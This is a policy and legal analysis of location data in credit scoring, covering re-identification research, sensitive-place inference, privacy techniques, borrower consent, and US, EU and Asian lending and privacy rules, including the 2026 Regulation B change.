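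A lender is unusually well placed to match anonymized location data to an applicant, because a loan application often gives the applicant's name, home address and employer. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, studied a public dataset of 100,000 people in Japan. The pair of squares containing home and work, each about 500 metres across, was unique for 68% of them. Adding one more frequently visited place raised this to 91%. For antenna areas, which are often larger, *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites an estimate that home and work alone single out up to 35% of users.

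The publishers of the Japanese data had removed the names and disguised the city and dates. Mishra and colleagues identified the city as Nagoya by comparing the density of records with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities. They worked out the dates from public holidays and a typhoon, but did not identify any individuals.

### Clinics, places of worship, shelters and union halls

If the real locations of the map squares are known, a list of the squares a person has been in shows which places they may have visited. Mishra and colleagues marked the squares that contained sensitive places such as hospitals, places of worship, political venues and support groups. Among people who had been in these squares, a single sensitive square almost never singled anyone out, but for more than half, the three sensitive squares they visited most formed a unique combination. This measures how identifiable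 people are, not how accurately a trace reveals an illness, since someone in a hospital's square may only have been waiting for a bus.

Location data has already been misused outside lending. Awasthi and colleagues cite reports that the US Defense Department obtained location data from a prayer app to monitor Muslim communities, and that buyers used brokers' data to track gay priests and visitors to abortion clinics.

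After a victim of domestic violence has spent a few weeks in a shelter, home-detection software would probably label the shelter as her home. If she gave her old address on a loan application, a lender might take the mismatch for fraud. Evening visits to a union hall on meeting days suggest membership, which would be awkward for the borrower if a payroll lender that works with the employer had the data.

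Awasthi and colleagues report that the data broker Cuebiq does not let users of its platform identify visits to healthcare sites. This protects people from a direct search for a clinic's visitors, but a score based on map squares can still use visits to the square containing the clinic, even if the clinic is not identified.

### Blurring hides people better than groups

Blurring means making locations less precise. *Spatio-Temporal Techniques for User Identification by means of GPS Mobility Data* (2015) reports that rounding GPS coordinates generally made people less unique, although a few rounded points still singled out many of them. Even when blurring hides individuals, it may leave most of the information about their group.

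The audit example had two neighbourhoods with 500 applicants each: North, where 70% belong to group A, and South, where 30% do. If a privacy rule replaced each trace with the name of the home neighbourhood, nobody could tell an applicant from 499 others. But in Case 1, where 20% of A and 10% of B default, the default rate is 17% in North and 13% in South. A lender with a 15% cut-off would refuse everyone in North, giving an adverse impact ratio of 0.43, the same as for a score based only on postcode. That is better than the 0.25 for a score based on visits to district X, but far below the four-fifths benchmark.

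Blurring can also lead a lender to judge people by their neighbours instead of individually. In Case 2, 18% of visitors to X and 12% of non-visitors default, whatever their group. The neighbourhood averages are 15.7% in North and 14.3% in South, so the lender again refuses everyone in North, including 190 people who never go to X, and accepts 190 people in South who do.

Random noise has similar limits. A common method, geo-indistinguishability, moves each recorded position by a random distance so that nearby places become hard to tell apart. For two true positions x and x′ at a distance d from each other, and any reported position y,

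P(y | x) ≤ e^(εd) P(y | x′),

where a smaller ε means more noise. When Mishra and colleagues applied this with a 1 km radius, the pattern of where people gathered still matched Nagoya better than any other city. Noise also averages out over repeated visits. If each night's position is about 1 km off in a random direction, the average over 30 nights is typically within about 200 metres of the person's home.

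The same protections can hide discrimination from an auditor, who needs to know each applicant's group. Group membership is sensitive too, but it is much easier to protect than a trace. In a technique called randomised response, each applicant might report their true group with a probability of 75% and the other group with a probability of 25%, so that no single answer is reliable. Of the 500 people whom the lender approved in the district X example, 100 belonged to A, and about 175 would answer "A". The auditor can recover the true number:

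(175 − 0.25 × 500) / 0.5 = 100.

The false answers would leave a margin of error of about 6 percentage points on A's approval rate of 20%. Small groups are harder to measure. If 200 of 10,000 applicants were Muslim, the margin of error on their estimated number would be about 170 people.

Randomised response works far worse on positions because there are so many possible answers. The Japanese grid has 40,000 squares, and at the same level of privacy a phone would report its true square about one time in 13,000. Mishra and colleagues tested the technique on the traces and found that it badly distorted the map at settings strong enough to protect people.

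### What Americans accept

Awasthi and colleagues surveyed 1,405 Americans, a roughly representative sample, about uses of their own location data. Each person rated five short scenarios on a scale from very uncomfortable to very comfortable. Each scenario combined one of nine kinds of recipient, one of ten purposes and a type of data. In one, a doctor wants detailed data on the person's walking to monitor their wellness. An interactive map or chart showed what the data would look like.

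The table gives the statistically significant odds ratios for comfort. If half of people were comfortable with the baseline, an odds ratio of 0.74 would mean that about 43% were comfortable, and 1.55 that about 61% were.

| | Baseline | More comfortable | Less comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of data | Detailed record of places visited | Walking activity without routes (1.58), home shown only as an area (1.55), workplace shown only as an area (1.46) | Exact routes of frequent trips (0.74) |
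| Recipient | Commercial entity | Family (4.09), emergency services (3.21), doctor (2.94), academic researchers (1.71) | Federal agency (0.78), employer (0.54) |
| Purpose | Showing advertisements | Designing walking and cycling routes (1.79) | Monitoring movement patterns (0.52) |

None of the survey's scenarios involved a lender or a loan. The closest purpose to credit scoring was probably monitoring movement patterns, which people liked least. People were not significantly more comfortable with a list of types of place than with the detailed record (1.18), so a lender that used only types of place, as Tan and colleagues did with their Southeast Asian borrowers, might not reassure applicants.

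Respondents preferred that the locations of their homes and workplaces be blurred, but this kind of blurring preserved the group signal in North and South. It is unclear how much blurring they wanted, because the survey's wording refers to a census tract while its map refers to a county, which is usually far larger. What people say they are comfortable with may also differ from what they accept when they need money.

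### Borrowers and loan apps

Kenyan borrowers whom Munyendo and colleagues interviewed often granted permissions despite misgivings because they needed the loan, as Akanji and colleagues summarise the interviews.

CGAP tested whether borrowers would pay more for privacy by offering Kenyans a choice between two real loans, the more expensive of which had stronger privacy protection. CGAP's *Study Shows Kenyan Borrowers Value Data Privacy Even During Pandemic* reports that more than half of the 100 people who borrowed chose the more expensive loan, and its *Data Privacy Concerns Influence Financial Behaviors in India, Kenya* puts the share at 52%. The sample was small, but nearly all borrowers would have taken the cheaper loan if they had cared only about cost. Of those who did take the cheaper loan, 60% still said that data privacy was extremely important to them.

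The Center for Financial Inclusion's *Privacy Perceptions Attitudes and Behaviors Perspectives from Indonesian Smartphone Users* reports that people were unwilling to pay extra to protect their data. They rarely read terms and conditions, and never in full.

Some users never see an app's request for permission. Pervez, Rahat and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 factory workers with limited literacy in Lahore, Pakistan, for *(Mis-)Informed Consent*. Most had never used a formal financial app, so the interviews are better evidence about phone permissions than about borrowing. Twenty-eight did not recall an app ever asking for permission, and only two could read and explain a finance app's privacy policy. Eight relied on relatives or shopkeepers to install apps, who would usually have answered the permission prompts for them.

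The researchers then played the workers a short spoken summary of an app's policy in Urdu. Most men and many women went from confident to cautious about installing the app. Pictures of possible harms made more of the women cautious, but the researchers had deliberately made the pictures alarming, so this was partly a test of persuasion.

### Consent as a ground for scoring

Applicants' permission to use their location is a weak defense against complaints about the resulting score when the lender requires that permission for a loan, as the Chinese microloan company appears to have done. Someone who needs money for rent may click "allow" without having a view on location scoring.

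Applicants also cannot foresee what the lender will infer. CGAP's *Time to Take Data Privacy Concerns Seriously in Digital Lending* warns that borrowers who skip long terms may be surprised by what they have accepted. Even those who read every word cannot know what the lender will infer, because the lender doesn't know which places will predict default until it has trained the model. CreditPrint, for example, turned each square of Hangzhou into 32 numbers with no stated meaning, which nobody could have explained to a customer in advance.

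Even when sharing location data is optional, refusing can count against an applicant. Suppose a lender cannot tell apart three people with default risks of 5%, 15% and 25%, so it treats each as a 15% risk. If a location trace would reveal each person's true risk, the first person gains by sharing one. The lender then puts the other two at 20%, so the second person gains by sharing too, and the lender can infer that the third, who refuses, has a risk of 25%. The effect is weaker if many low-risk people refuse on principle, but a lender could still treat a missing trace as a bad sign.

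One person's consent also doesn't cover the other people whom their data helps to score. CreditPrint's region score rates a map square by its visitors' unpaid phone bills. If a square scored 25% based on 200 visitors, the score would barely change if one reliable payer withdrew their data. A newcomer who gives the lender only an address in that square gets the same score, based on other people's data. The visitors and the newcomer cannot consent on each other's behalf.

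The argument for letting applicants trade location data for credit is that those without a credit file may otherwise be refused or offered a much more expensive loan. The Kenyan apps that Munyendo and colleagues studied lend to people who have neither a credit history nor collateral. Such people may reasonably decide that a loan is worth sharing a few months of location data. Cenfri's *A fair exchange*, which reports 2025 surveys of Kenyans, found that people saw their data as an asset that could bring better financial outcomes and weighed the benefits against the risks. A ban would let rule-makers, most of whom would have credit files, override that judgement.

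There is a good case for letting people share data if they have a real choice and the data improves their chances of getting credit. In CGAP's experiment, nearly half the borrowers took the cheaper, less private loan, and their decision deserves respect because they could have taken the more private one. Akanji and colleagues found that several loan apps provided their core service without sensitive permissions, though they did not compare approval rates or prices. Lu and colleagues' experiment suggests that phone data as a whole can help poorer applicants, but it does not show how much of that help came from GPS data.

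## United States lending law: discrimination, reasons for refusal and credit reporting

Lending law still protects applicants who agree to share their location data. Three federal statutes matter most in the United States, though none of them bans location data as such. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in every kind of lending and requires lenders to explain refusals. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers companies that supply lenders with information about people.

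### Regulation B and the effects test

Congress passed ECOA in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the use of consumer credit rights. ECOA does not cover disability. A lender that lowers personal loan applicants' scores for visiting a dialysis clinic is therefore less likely to violate ECOA than one that lowers them for visiting a mosque or a welfare office, although the Americans with Disabilities Act may still apply.

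Regulation B, which implements the Act, lets a lender consider any information it obtains, provided the lender does not use it to discriminate on one of those grounds. A location variable is therefore lawful until someone shows that its use discriminates. From 1977, this could be shown through either disparate treatment or the effects test, Regulation B's name for disparate impact. The Federal Reserve borrowed the effects test from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court had ruled against an employer whose diploma and test requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones and had no proven connection with doing the job well.

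Under the effects test, a practice with a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group was unlawful unless it served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by means with a less disparate effect. The official commentary gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft, which would turn away more women and minority applicants but would probably be lawful if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness.

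In December 2019, while the test was in force, the Federal Reserve, the CFPB and three other regulators issued a joint statement on alternative data. They wrote that it could speed up credit decisions and help people whom ordinary scores leave out, and they singled out cash-flow data from bank accounts as promising. They also told lenders that riskier data called for stronger controls, and they did not approve location scores.

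### The rule of April 2026

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, amended Regulation B to state that the effects test does not apply under the Act. It also deleted a warning that neutral factors in a credit score could be challenged under that test. Neutral criteria remain unlawful only if they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of those characteristics.

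The CFPB based its case on the statute's wording. In the *Inclusive Communities* decision of 2015, the Supreme Court held that antidiscrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's mindset, and that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act qualifies because it makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The CFPB found no comparable phrase in ECOA, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and the other traits. The Federal Reserve had relied on committee reports from the 1970s, one of which named *Griggs* as a guide, but the CFPB thought these could not make up for the missing words.

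Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Some argued that Congress had taken "on the basis of" from *Griggs*. The CFPB replied that *Griggs* used that phrase and "because of" interchangeably. Others pointed out that ECOA treats intent as one factor in setting punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The agency answered that the factor might only separate degrees of intent, such as knowing and purposeful conduct.

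The Fair Housing Act's lending provision raises a harder objection, because the Supreme Court read it to cover disparate impact even though it has no effects language either. The CFPB responded that this provision also contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless unless disparate impact were unlawful, whereas ECOA's exemptions only excuse the open use of traits such as age. The statutes do differ in this way, but the Court explained its reading of the lending provision so briefly that another court could reasonably read ECOA the same way.

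Lower courts had tended toward the opposite view from the CFPB's. Two federal appeals courts had found that ECOA covers disparate impact, though a later ruling set one of those decisions aside on other grounds, and two more had assumed it without deciding. The Ninth Circuit did so in a 1982 case against American Express, which had cancelled a widow's card under a policy that ended supplementary cards when the main cardholder died. The CFPB found the reasoning in these cases thin, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

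Opponents also warned that intentional discrimination is especially hard to prove when software makes the decision. The CFPB answered that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and that Congress had chosen not to impose it. In its cost-benefit analysis, the CFPB expected that lenders might adopt models that use additional data sources. It also accepted that some people harmed by neutral policies might be more likely to be refused credit or charged more, and would lose a means of redress.

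### One district under the old and new tests

The lender in the earlier example, which refuses everyone who visits district X, approves 20% of group A and 80% of group B. If these are racial groups, an applicant from A could easily have shown a disproportionate effect under the old test.

The lender would then have pointed out that not lending to visitors to X cuts the default rate among its borrowers from 15% to 12%. This is a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness in both Case 2, where X reveals individual risk, and Case 1, where X reveals only race. A court might have been reluctant to accept a business need that depended on race predicting default, but the applicant would first have needed data on default within each group to show that it did.

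The last step would often have decided the case. Suppose a rule based on overdrafts also approved 500 people with a 12% default rate, but 220 came from A and 280 from B. The approval rates would be 44% and 56%, a ratio of 0.79 instead of 0.25, and the lender would have had to give up X. If the default rate under that rule were 12.5%, the two sides would have argued over whether the overdraft rule worked "as well", as Upstart and its monitor did.

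Under the new test, neither the gap nor the alternative settles anything. The lender's reasons do.

| What the lender did | Until July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software picked X from thousands of places, and nobody checked who goes there | Unlawful if a less disparate rule worked as well | Lawful |
| A manager chose X in order to avoid A | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| An audit revealed the effect on A, and the lender kept X because it was profitable | Unlawful if a less disparate rule worked as well | Probably lawful |

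The last row depends on how courts define intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that intent means acting because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. Under that standard, a lender that knew about the harm and accepted it would not have intended to discriminate.

An industry group asked the CFPB to state that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove disparate treatment. The agency declined and left the question to the courts, so a ratio of 0.25 can still support a claim about motive. But a lender whose software chose the variable can easily deny that it meant to discriminate. Emails, design documents and lists of flagged places would usually be stronger evidence.

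The new test also gives lenders a reason not to find out what their location data represents. A variable called "visits to mosques" is hardly neutral, but the same visits recorded as grid square 4,107 appear neutral until someone proves that a person at the company knew the square contained a mosque and used it for that reason.

### Testing, targeted help and advertising

Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still check their own decisions with proxy analysis, which estimates applicants' race or sex. The CFPB declined because it thought that useful guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority to advise on other laws. It did not forbid the practice, so an audit with BISG remains possible.

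Acting on the results carries more legal risk. Elsewhere in the rule, the CFPB expressed concern that fear of disparate-impact claims pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race, which may itself be discrimination. That concern has some basis in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded a promotion exam after seeing the racial results. A lender that drops X before scoring anyone is in a safer position than that city, because it takes no earned result away from any applicant. Cautious lawyers may still advise the lender against writing "improves the ratio for A" in the file.

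The ban on intentional proxies also applies to criteria meant to help. A lender that offered lower rates in certain census tracts because most residents were Black would be using the tracts as an intentional proxy for race. For-profit lenders can also no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes. The CFPB encouraged them to use other factors, so a programme open to anyone in a low-income tract looks safer, provided the lender really chose the tract because of income.

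The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban now covers only words and images that a lender knows or should know would make a reasonable person expect worse treatment because of a protected trait. A lender that used location data to hide its advertisements from phones in district X would probably not violate the ban, because hiding an advertisement communicates nothing to the people who don't see it. The CFPB acknowledged that some lenders may leave groups out of advertising campaigns.

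### The lawsuits

Two nonprofit groups, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and Rise Economy, and two fair-lending consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. They argue that the rule contradicts the statute, exceeds the agency's powers and skipped required procedures. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they also claim the rule is invalid because of how the CFPB's acting director came to hold the post. NFHA says the rule raises the risk of harm from lenders' algorithms as well as from their policies.

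The plaintiffs did not ask Judge Beryl Howell to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, so it has applied to lenders since July. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments are due to finish on 12 January 2027. It expects the losing side to appeal and thinks the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October. The suit challenges the changes on disparate impact, discouragement and special credit programmes, according to NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Federal agencies have 60 days from service to answer a complaint, so the case had barely begun by early December.

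A win for either set of plaintiffs could restore the old text, but it would not by itself settle whether ECOA covers disparate impact in a dispute between an applicant and a lender. Since *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a refused applicant can argue that the Act itself forbids the use of X, whatever Regulation B contains. Federal agencies are unlikely to help. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped bringing disparate-impact claims.

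### Home loans and state law

The Fair Housing Act covers loans to buy, build, improve or repair a home, and loans secured by one. It bars discrimination based on disability and family status, as well as race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. So a mortgage model that penalised visits to a dialysis clinic or daily trips to a nursery would raise problems under the Act that ECOA might not cover.

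Plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act because the Supreme Court recognised them in *Inclusive Communities*, but they must identify the policy that causes the disparity. That is easy when a lender refuses everyone who visits a particular place, but much harder when a model combines data on thousands of places. In January, HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed repealing its regulations on these claims, including the burden-shifting test it adopted in 2013. Under that test, a lender must justify a harmful practice and can still lose if a less discriminatory one would serve its purpose. Repeal would not undo the Court's decision, but it would leave the courts to develop the standard (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026).

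The same score, based on visits to a particular place, may therefore be open to challenge on a mortgage but not on a car loan. Such a challenge would not cover most of the loans for which companies have promoted location scoring, since these are small and unconnected with a home.

State law fills part of the gap. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. She alleged that its refinancing model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the default rate of former students at each applicant's college. She also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had automatically refused some people because of their immigration status. Earnest agreed to test its models and change its practices. No court ruled on the allegations, so the settlement sets no precedent.

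The college variable worked much like CreditPrint's region score, since both score people based on the defaults of others who go to the same place. A state with similar law could bring the same kind of case over district X, but it could no longer cite Regulation B to support the disparate-impact claim.

Fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 affirming that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending (NFHA, 2026). The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026). An April 2025 executive order also told the US attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides such state rules.

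### Specific reasons for a refusal

The CFPB's 2026 rule did not change the duty to give reasons. Under ECOA, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Regulation B requires the principal reasons, and citing "internal standards" or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough. According to the commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored, even if the applicant may not see how they relate to repayment, and giving more than four is unlikely to help.

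In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that a lender could not excuse a vague notice by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. A 2023 circular applied the same requirement for specific reasons to newer kinds of data. If a lender cut a credit limit because of spending habits, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and the lender might have to give the type of shop, the location of the business or the goods involved. The agency withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, but the statute still requires specific reasons and has no exception for complicated models.

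A notice that met the standard for an invented applicant might read:

> We cannot approve your application for a $2,000 personal loan. Our principal reasons are your repeated visits to the Canal Street district between March and August 2026 and the high balance on your credit card compared with its limit. Our information about the places you visited came from Example Mobility Reports, a consumer reporting agency, which did not make this decision and cannot explain it. You can get a free copy of its report on you if you ask within 60 days, and you can dispute anything in it that is inaccurate or incomplete.

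A full notice would also include contact details, any credit score the lender used, and a standard paragraph on discrimination.

The commentary does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so even a notice this specific can omit the fact that other visitors to Canal Street had defaulted. The notice gives the applicant reason to suspect discrimination, and perhaps to find a lawyer, but not enough information to prove it.

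A lender whose model has many location variables can easily hide the principal reasons for a refusal, deliberately or not. Suppose a high card balance lowers an applicant's score by 20 points and 200 grid squares lower it by 0.2 points each, or 40 points together. If the lender ranked the variables one by one, it would list the card balance first and never mention location, which caused two-thirds of the loss. Regulation B does not allow a lender to omit a principal reason, so the lender should group the squares before ranking them. A lender that cannot group them, as might happen with CreditPrint's unlabelled numbers, should not use the model.

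If a lender answers an application with a more expensive offer and the applicant accepts it, Regulation B does not count this as a refusal, and ECOA does not require the lender to give reasons. For example, a lender that charged people who had visited a particular place three percentage points more would have to give reasons only to those who turned the offer down.

### When a seller of location data is a credit reporting agency

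Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company is a consumer reporting agency if, for payment, it regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers in order to supply reports to others. The Act covers a report if it bears on things like a person's creditworthiness, character or "mode of living", and if it is used, is expected to be used or was collected to help decide on credit, insurance or employment. A record of someone's movements over months easily bears on their mode of living, so whether the Act covers it usually depends on its purpose.

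| How the lender gets the location data | Does the Act treat it as a consumer report? |
|---|---|
| From its own app or its own card records | No, because no outside company supplies it |
| From a bank that passes on only its own customers' transactions | Usually not, because the Act excludes a company's first-hand dealings |
| From a company that gathers traces from many apps and sells scores to lenders | Yes |
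| From a broker that sells traces for advertising and bars their use in lending | Disputed, and dependent on what the broker expected |

If the Act applies, the seller may supply the data only for a purpose the law permits, such as a credit application. It must show people their files on request, follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, investigate disputes (usually within 30 days), and delete entries it cannot verify. These duties would matter for location data because software can match a stop to the wrong building. The Act also requires a lender to give notice when it uses a report to set materially worse terms than others get, which covers some price increases that Regulation B does not.

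The applicant has much weaker rights when the seller is not a reporting agency. After a refusal based on outside information, the applicant can learn the nature of that information by writing to the lender within 60 days. Neither the lender nor the seller has to provide a copy of the information or correct it. When a lender uses data from its own app, as in most of the documented cases of phone-based lending, the applicant has only the right to a statement of reasons under ECOA.

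A seller cannot avoid the Act just by denying that it is a reporting agency. Spokeo, which compiled online profiles of people and marketed them to recruiters, changed its terms to say it was not a reporting agency, but still paid $800,000 in 2012 to settle Federal Trade Commission charges. The commission based its later orders against location data companies on a different law, which bans unfair and deceptive practices.

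In December 2024 the CFPB proposed a rule that would have settled much of the dispute over brokers. A broker's data would have counted as a consumer report if the buyer used it to decide on credit, even if the broker had not expected that use. Brokers that sold people's credit histories, credit scores, debt payments or incomes would generally have counted as reporting agencies, whatever the buyer's purpose. The agency withdrew the proposal in May 2025. A refused applicant who suspects that a lender bought location data from advertising therefore still has to show what the broker expected, which depends on contracts and sales material that the applicant has never seen.

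## Rules on location data and automated scoring: US privacy enforcement, Europe, Asia and Africa

Lending law applies once a lender makes a decision. Privacy rules can apply earlier and keep location data from reaching the lender. Some countries also limit what a score may contain or require lenders to explain and test it. The United States relies mainly on enforcement against individual companies. The EU regulates every stage from data collection to the lending decision, though its requirement to test credit models for bias does not take effect until December 2027. Indian rules place few limits on the scoring model but bar lending apps from accessing the phone data that a movement score needs.

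### Limits on collecting and selling location data

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the FTC has used its power against unfair and deceptive practices. Between January 2024 and January 2025 it issued orders against four location data companies. It barred InMarket from selling any precise location data, and barred X-Mode (later Outlogic), Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla from selling data about visits to sensitive places, such as clinics, places of worship, union offices and domestic violence shelters. The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla had collected people's locations from the automated auctions in which advertisers bid to show someone an ad, even when Mobilewalla lost the auction.

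A lender that bought a trace from Gravy Analytics should therefore find no clinics or mosques in it, but visits to the pawnshop, the bar and district X could all remain. The orders classify places by type, whereas a score can pick up any place whose visitors have something in common. If worshippers usually go on to the same halal butcher, deleting the mosque leaves much of the same information in the trace. Companies not named in the orders can keep selling such data until the FTC acts against them or a state law stops them.

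The FTC order closest to credit scoring is against General Motors (GM). The agency alleged that GM used a misleading enrolment process for its OnStar connected-car service and Smart Driver feature, then sold drivers' precise locations and records of their hard braking, speeding and late-night driving without their consent. According to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against GM and OnStar*, the FTC alleged that consumer reporting agencies put the data into reports that insurers used to deny cover and set rates. The allegation did not involve lenders, but credit data also passes from a company that collects it to an agency that compiles it, and then to a firm that uses it to make decisions.

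The FTC's order against GM became final on 14 January 2026 (Parker Poe, *FTC Finalizes Order Alleging Improper Collection and Sale of Geolocation Data*, 2026). It bars GM from giving drivers' location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must get express consent before it collects, uses or shares such data, with some exceptions such as emergencies. It must also let US customers request a copy of their data, ask for its deletion and, where the car allows, switch off precise location tracking. From 2031, GM could again supply reporting agencies with the data of drivers who consent. The FTC's summary of the ban mentions only reporting agencies, so even during the ban GM could apparently send a driver's data directly to a lender if the driver consents. A person who needs a car loan might readily do so.

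Some states restrict sales more broadly. Maryland's privacy law, in force since October 2025, bans the sale of sensitive data, including precise location, even with consent. Since January 2026, Oregon has banned the sale of location data accurate to within 1,750 feet (about 533 metres). A broker could probably avoid the Oregon ban by rounding positions to 1 km squares, the size CreditPrint used, because the centre of each square is 707 metres from its corners. CreditPrint's region scores needed no finer data. Both states also exempt data that the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates, so that Act, rather than the state sales bans, applies to a company that openly sells movement scores to lenders. The state bans mainly stop brokers that sell for advertising.

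For phone lenders, Google's rules may matter more than any of these. Google's *Financial Services* policy bars apps for personal loans, lines of credit and early wage payments from reading precise location, contacts, photos or the full list of installed apps. The ban took effect on 31 May 2023, according to The Legal 500 (2023), a guide to law firms. It does not cover approximate location, which on Android means an area of about 3 square kilometres, or three of CreditPrint's squares. Approximate location usually reveals someone's home district and the length of their commute, but it is too coarse to show which clinic they visited or confirm that they are at work. The ban therefore blocks the sort of attendance check EarnIn has used.

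Compliance with Google's rule is patchy, as Akanji and colleagues' study of Indonesian loan apps showed. Vendors have adapted to some extent. Credolab, which sells scores based on phone data, lists the banned permissions in its *Google Play Personal Loans Policy* and promotes a product built on "permitted, stable signals". That description is a sales claim, and Credolab's clients may not all have switched.

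Google also helps enforce national licensing. It accepts Kenyan loan apps only from lenders in the central bank's directory or from platforms that work with them, and it requires Nigerian loan apps to have an approval letter from the country's competition and consumer regulator. Under Google's *Personal Loans in India*, new apps had to be on the Reserve Bank of India's public list from 30 October 2025, and existing ones had until 28 January 2026 to be listed. A lender that distributes its app outside Google's store avoids these checks.

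Apple's App Review Guidelines cap the cost of loans offered through apps in its store at 36% a year and forbid loans due in full within 60 days, but they do not specifically ban lenders from using location data. Apps in general may use location only where it is directly relevant to their features, and a lender could argue that scoring is such a feature. iPhone users can limit any app to their approximate location, although a loan applicant may worry that doing so will affect the loan.

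India has the most direct restriction on collection. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) forbids the apps of non-bank lenders and their agents from accessing files, contacts or call logs. The app may read the location once, with explicit consent, and only to sign up the customer and verify their identity. A lender that obeys the rule cannot build a movement score from its app, because one position is not enough to calculate entropy, commuting distance or the number of places visited. It also could not use the phone's location permission for the check BillCut describes, which compares every login with the borrower's usual city, although it might estimate the city from the internet connection.

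The Legal 500 asked whether Google's ban would clash with India's one-time access. Together, the two rules allow Android apps only a single approximate location reading. The Indian rules, updated in July 2026, require a lender's compliance officer to certify that its apps comply. The Reserve Bank of India publishes the resulting list without checking it, so a listing doesn't prove that an app leaves location data alone. According to a Reserve Bank press release, it issued the rules separately for 11 types of regulated company, so a bank has to consult the version for its type.

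By contrast, Indonesia's financial regulator, OJK, lets licensed lending apps access only the phone's camera, microphone and location. This keeps lenders from collecting contacts, which some had used to shame borrowers, but still lets them collect the data needed to score borrowers on their movements. The rule may explain why so many Indonesian apps still ask for precise location despite Google's ban.

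Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 gives extra protection to sensitive data such as health, belief, ethnic origin and marital status, but not to location. The country's data protection commissioner has fined digital lenders, though the best-known cases concerned messages to borrowers' contacts, not location scores.

In China, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 classifies a person's whereabouts as sensitive. To use such data, a company must have a specific purpose, a sufficient need and the person's separate consent. The microloan company in Lu and colleagues' experiment collected its data before the law existed. Today it would also have to justify why it needed six months of movement data for so small a loan.

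### Limits on what a score may use

The EU has the most specific limits on the data that goes into a credit decision. The Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), requires lenders to assess applicants using information on "the consumer's income and expenses and other financial and economic circumstances" that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. This may include evidence of income, assets and debts, but not the special categories of data defined in data protection law. Lenders may not use social networks as a source.

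The directive binds lenders through national laws. Member states had to pass these laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), a legal news site. The directive excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000.

The directive mentions location neither in its examples of permitted data nor in its prohibitions. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2021) had urged lawmakers to specify which data lenders should and should not use, and to prohibit special categories of data outright. Lawmakers adopted the prohibition but kept the list of permitted data open-ended. A lender could therefore argue that a regular commute is evidence of a steady job, and so of an applicant's economic circumstances. It could add that the directive forbids assessments based only on credit history, which would shut out people who have none.

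The necessity requirement is a strong reply to that argument. A payslip or bank statement shows income directly, while movement gives only a rough guess at it, as in Wang and colleagues' Shenzhen study. Recital 55, part of the directive's explanatory text published by the Council of the EU, ties the requirement to data minimisation, the principle that a company should process no more personal data than its purpose needs. The lender's best case would be an applicant who is paid in cash and has no other evidence of regular work, such as a cleaner with several clients. Region scores look much harder to defend, because the default rate of other people in a grid square is not evidence of this consumer's income or expenses. The directive had applied for only about two weeks by early December 2026, so courts have yet to interpret it on these points.

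The prohibition on special categories is firmer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines them as data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, along with genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. Location, sex and age are not on the list. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can fall into a special category if it reveals such a trait indirectly. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), about people's browsing, it added that the rule applies even if the inference is wrong or the company does not want to make it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the Court treats the whole set as sensitive.

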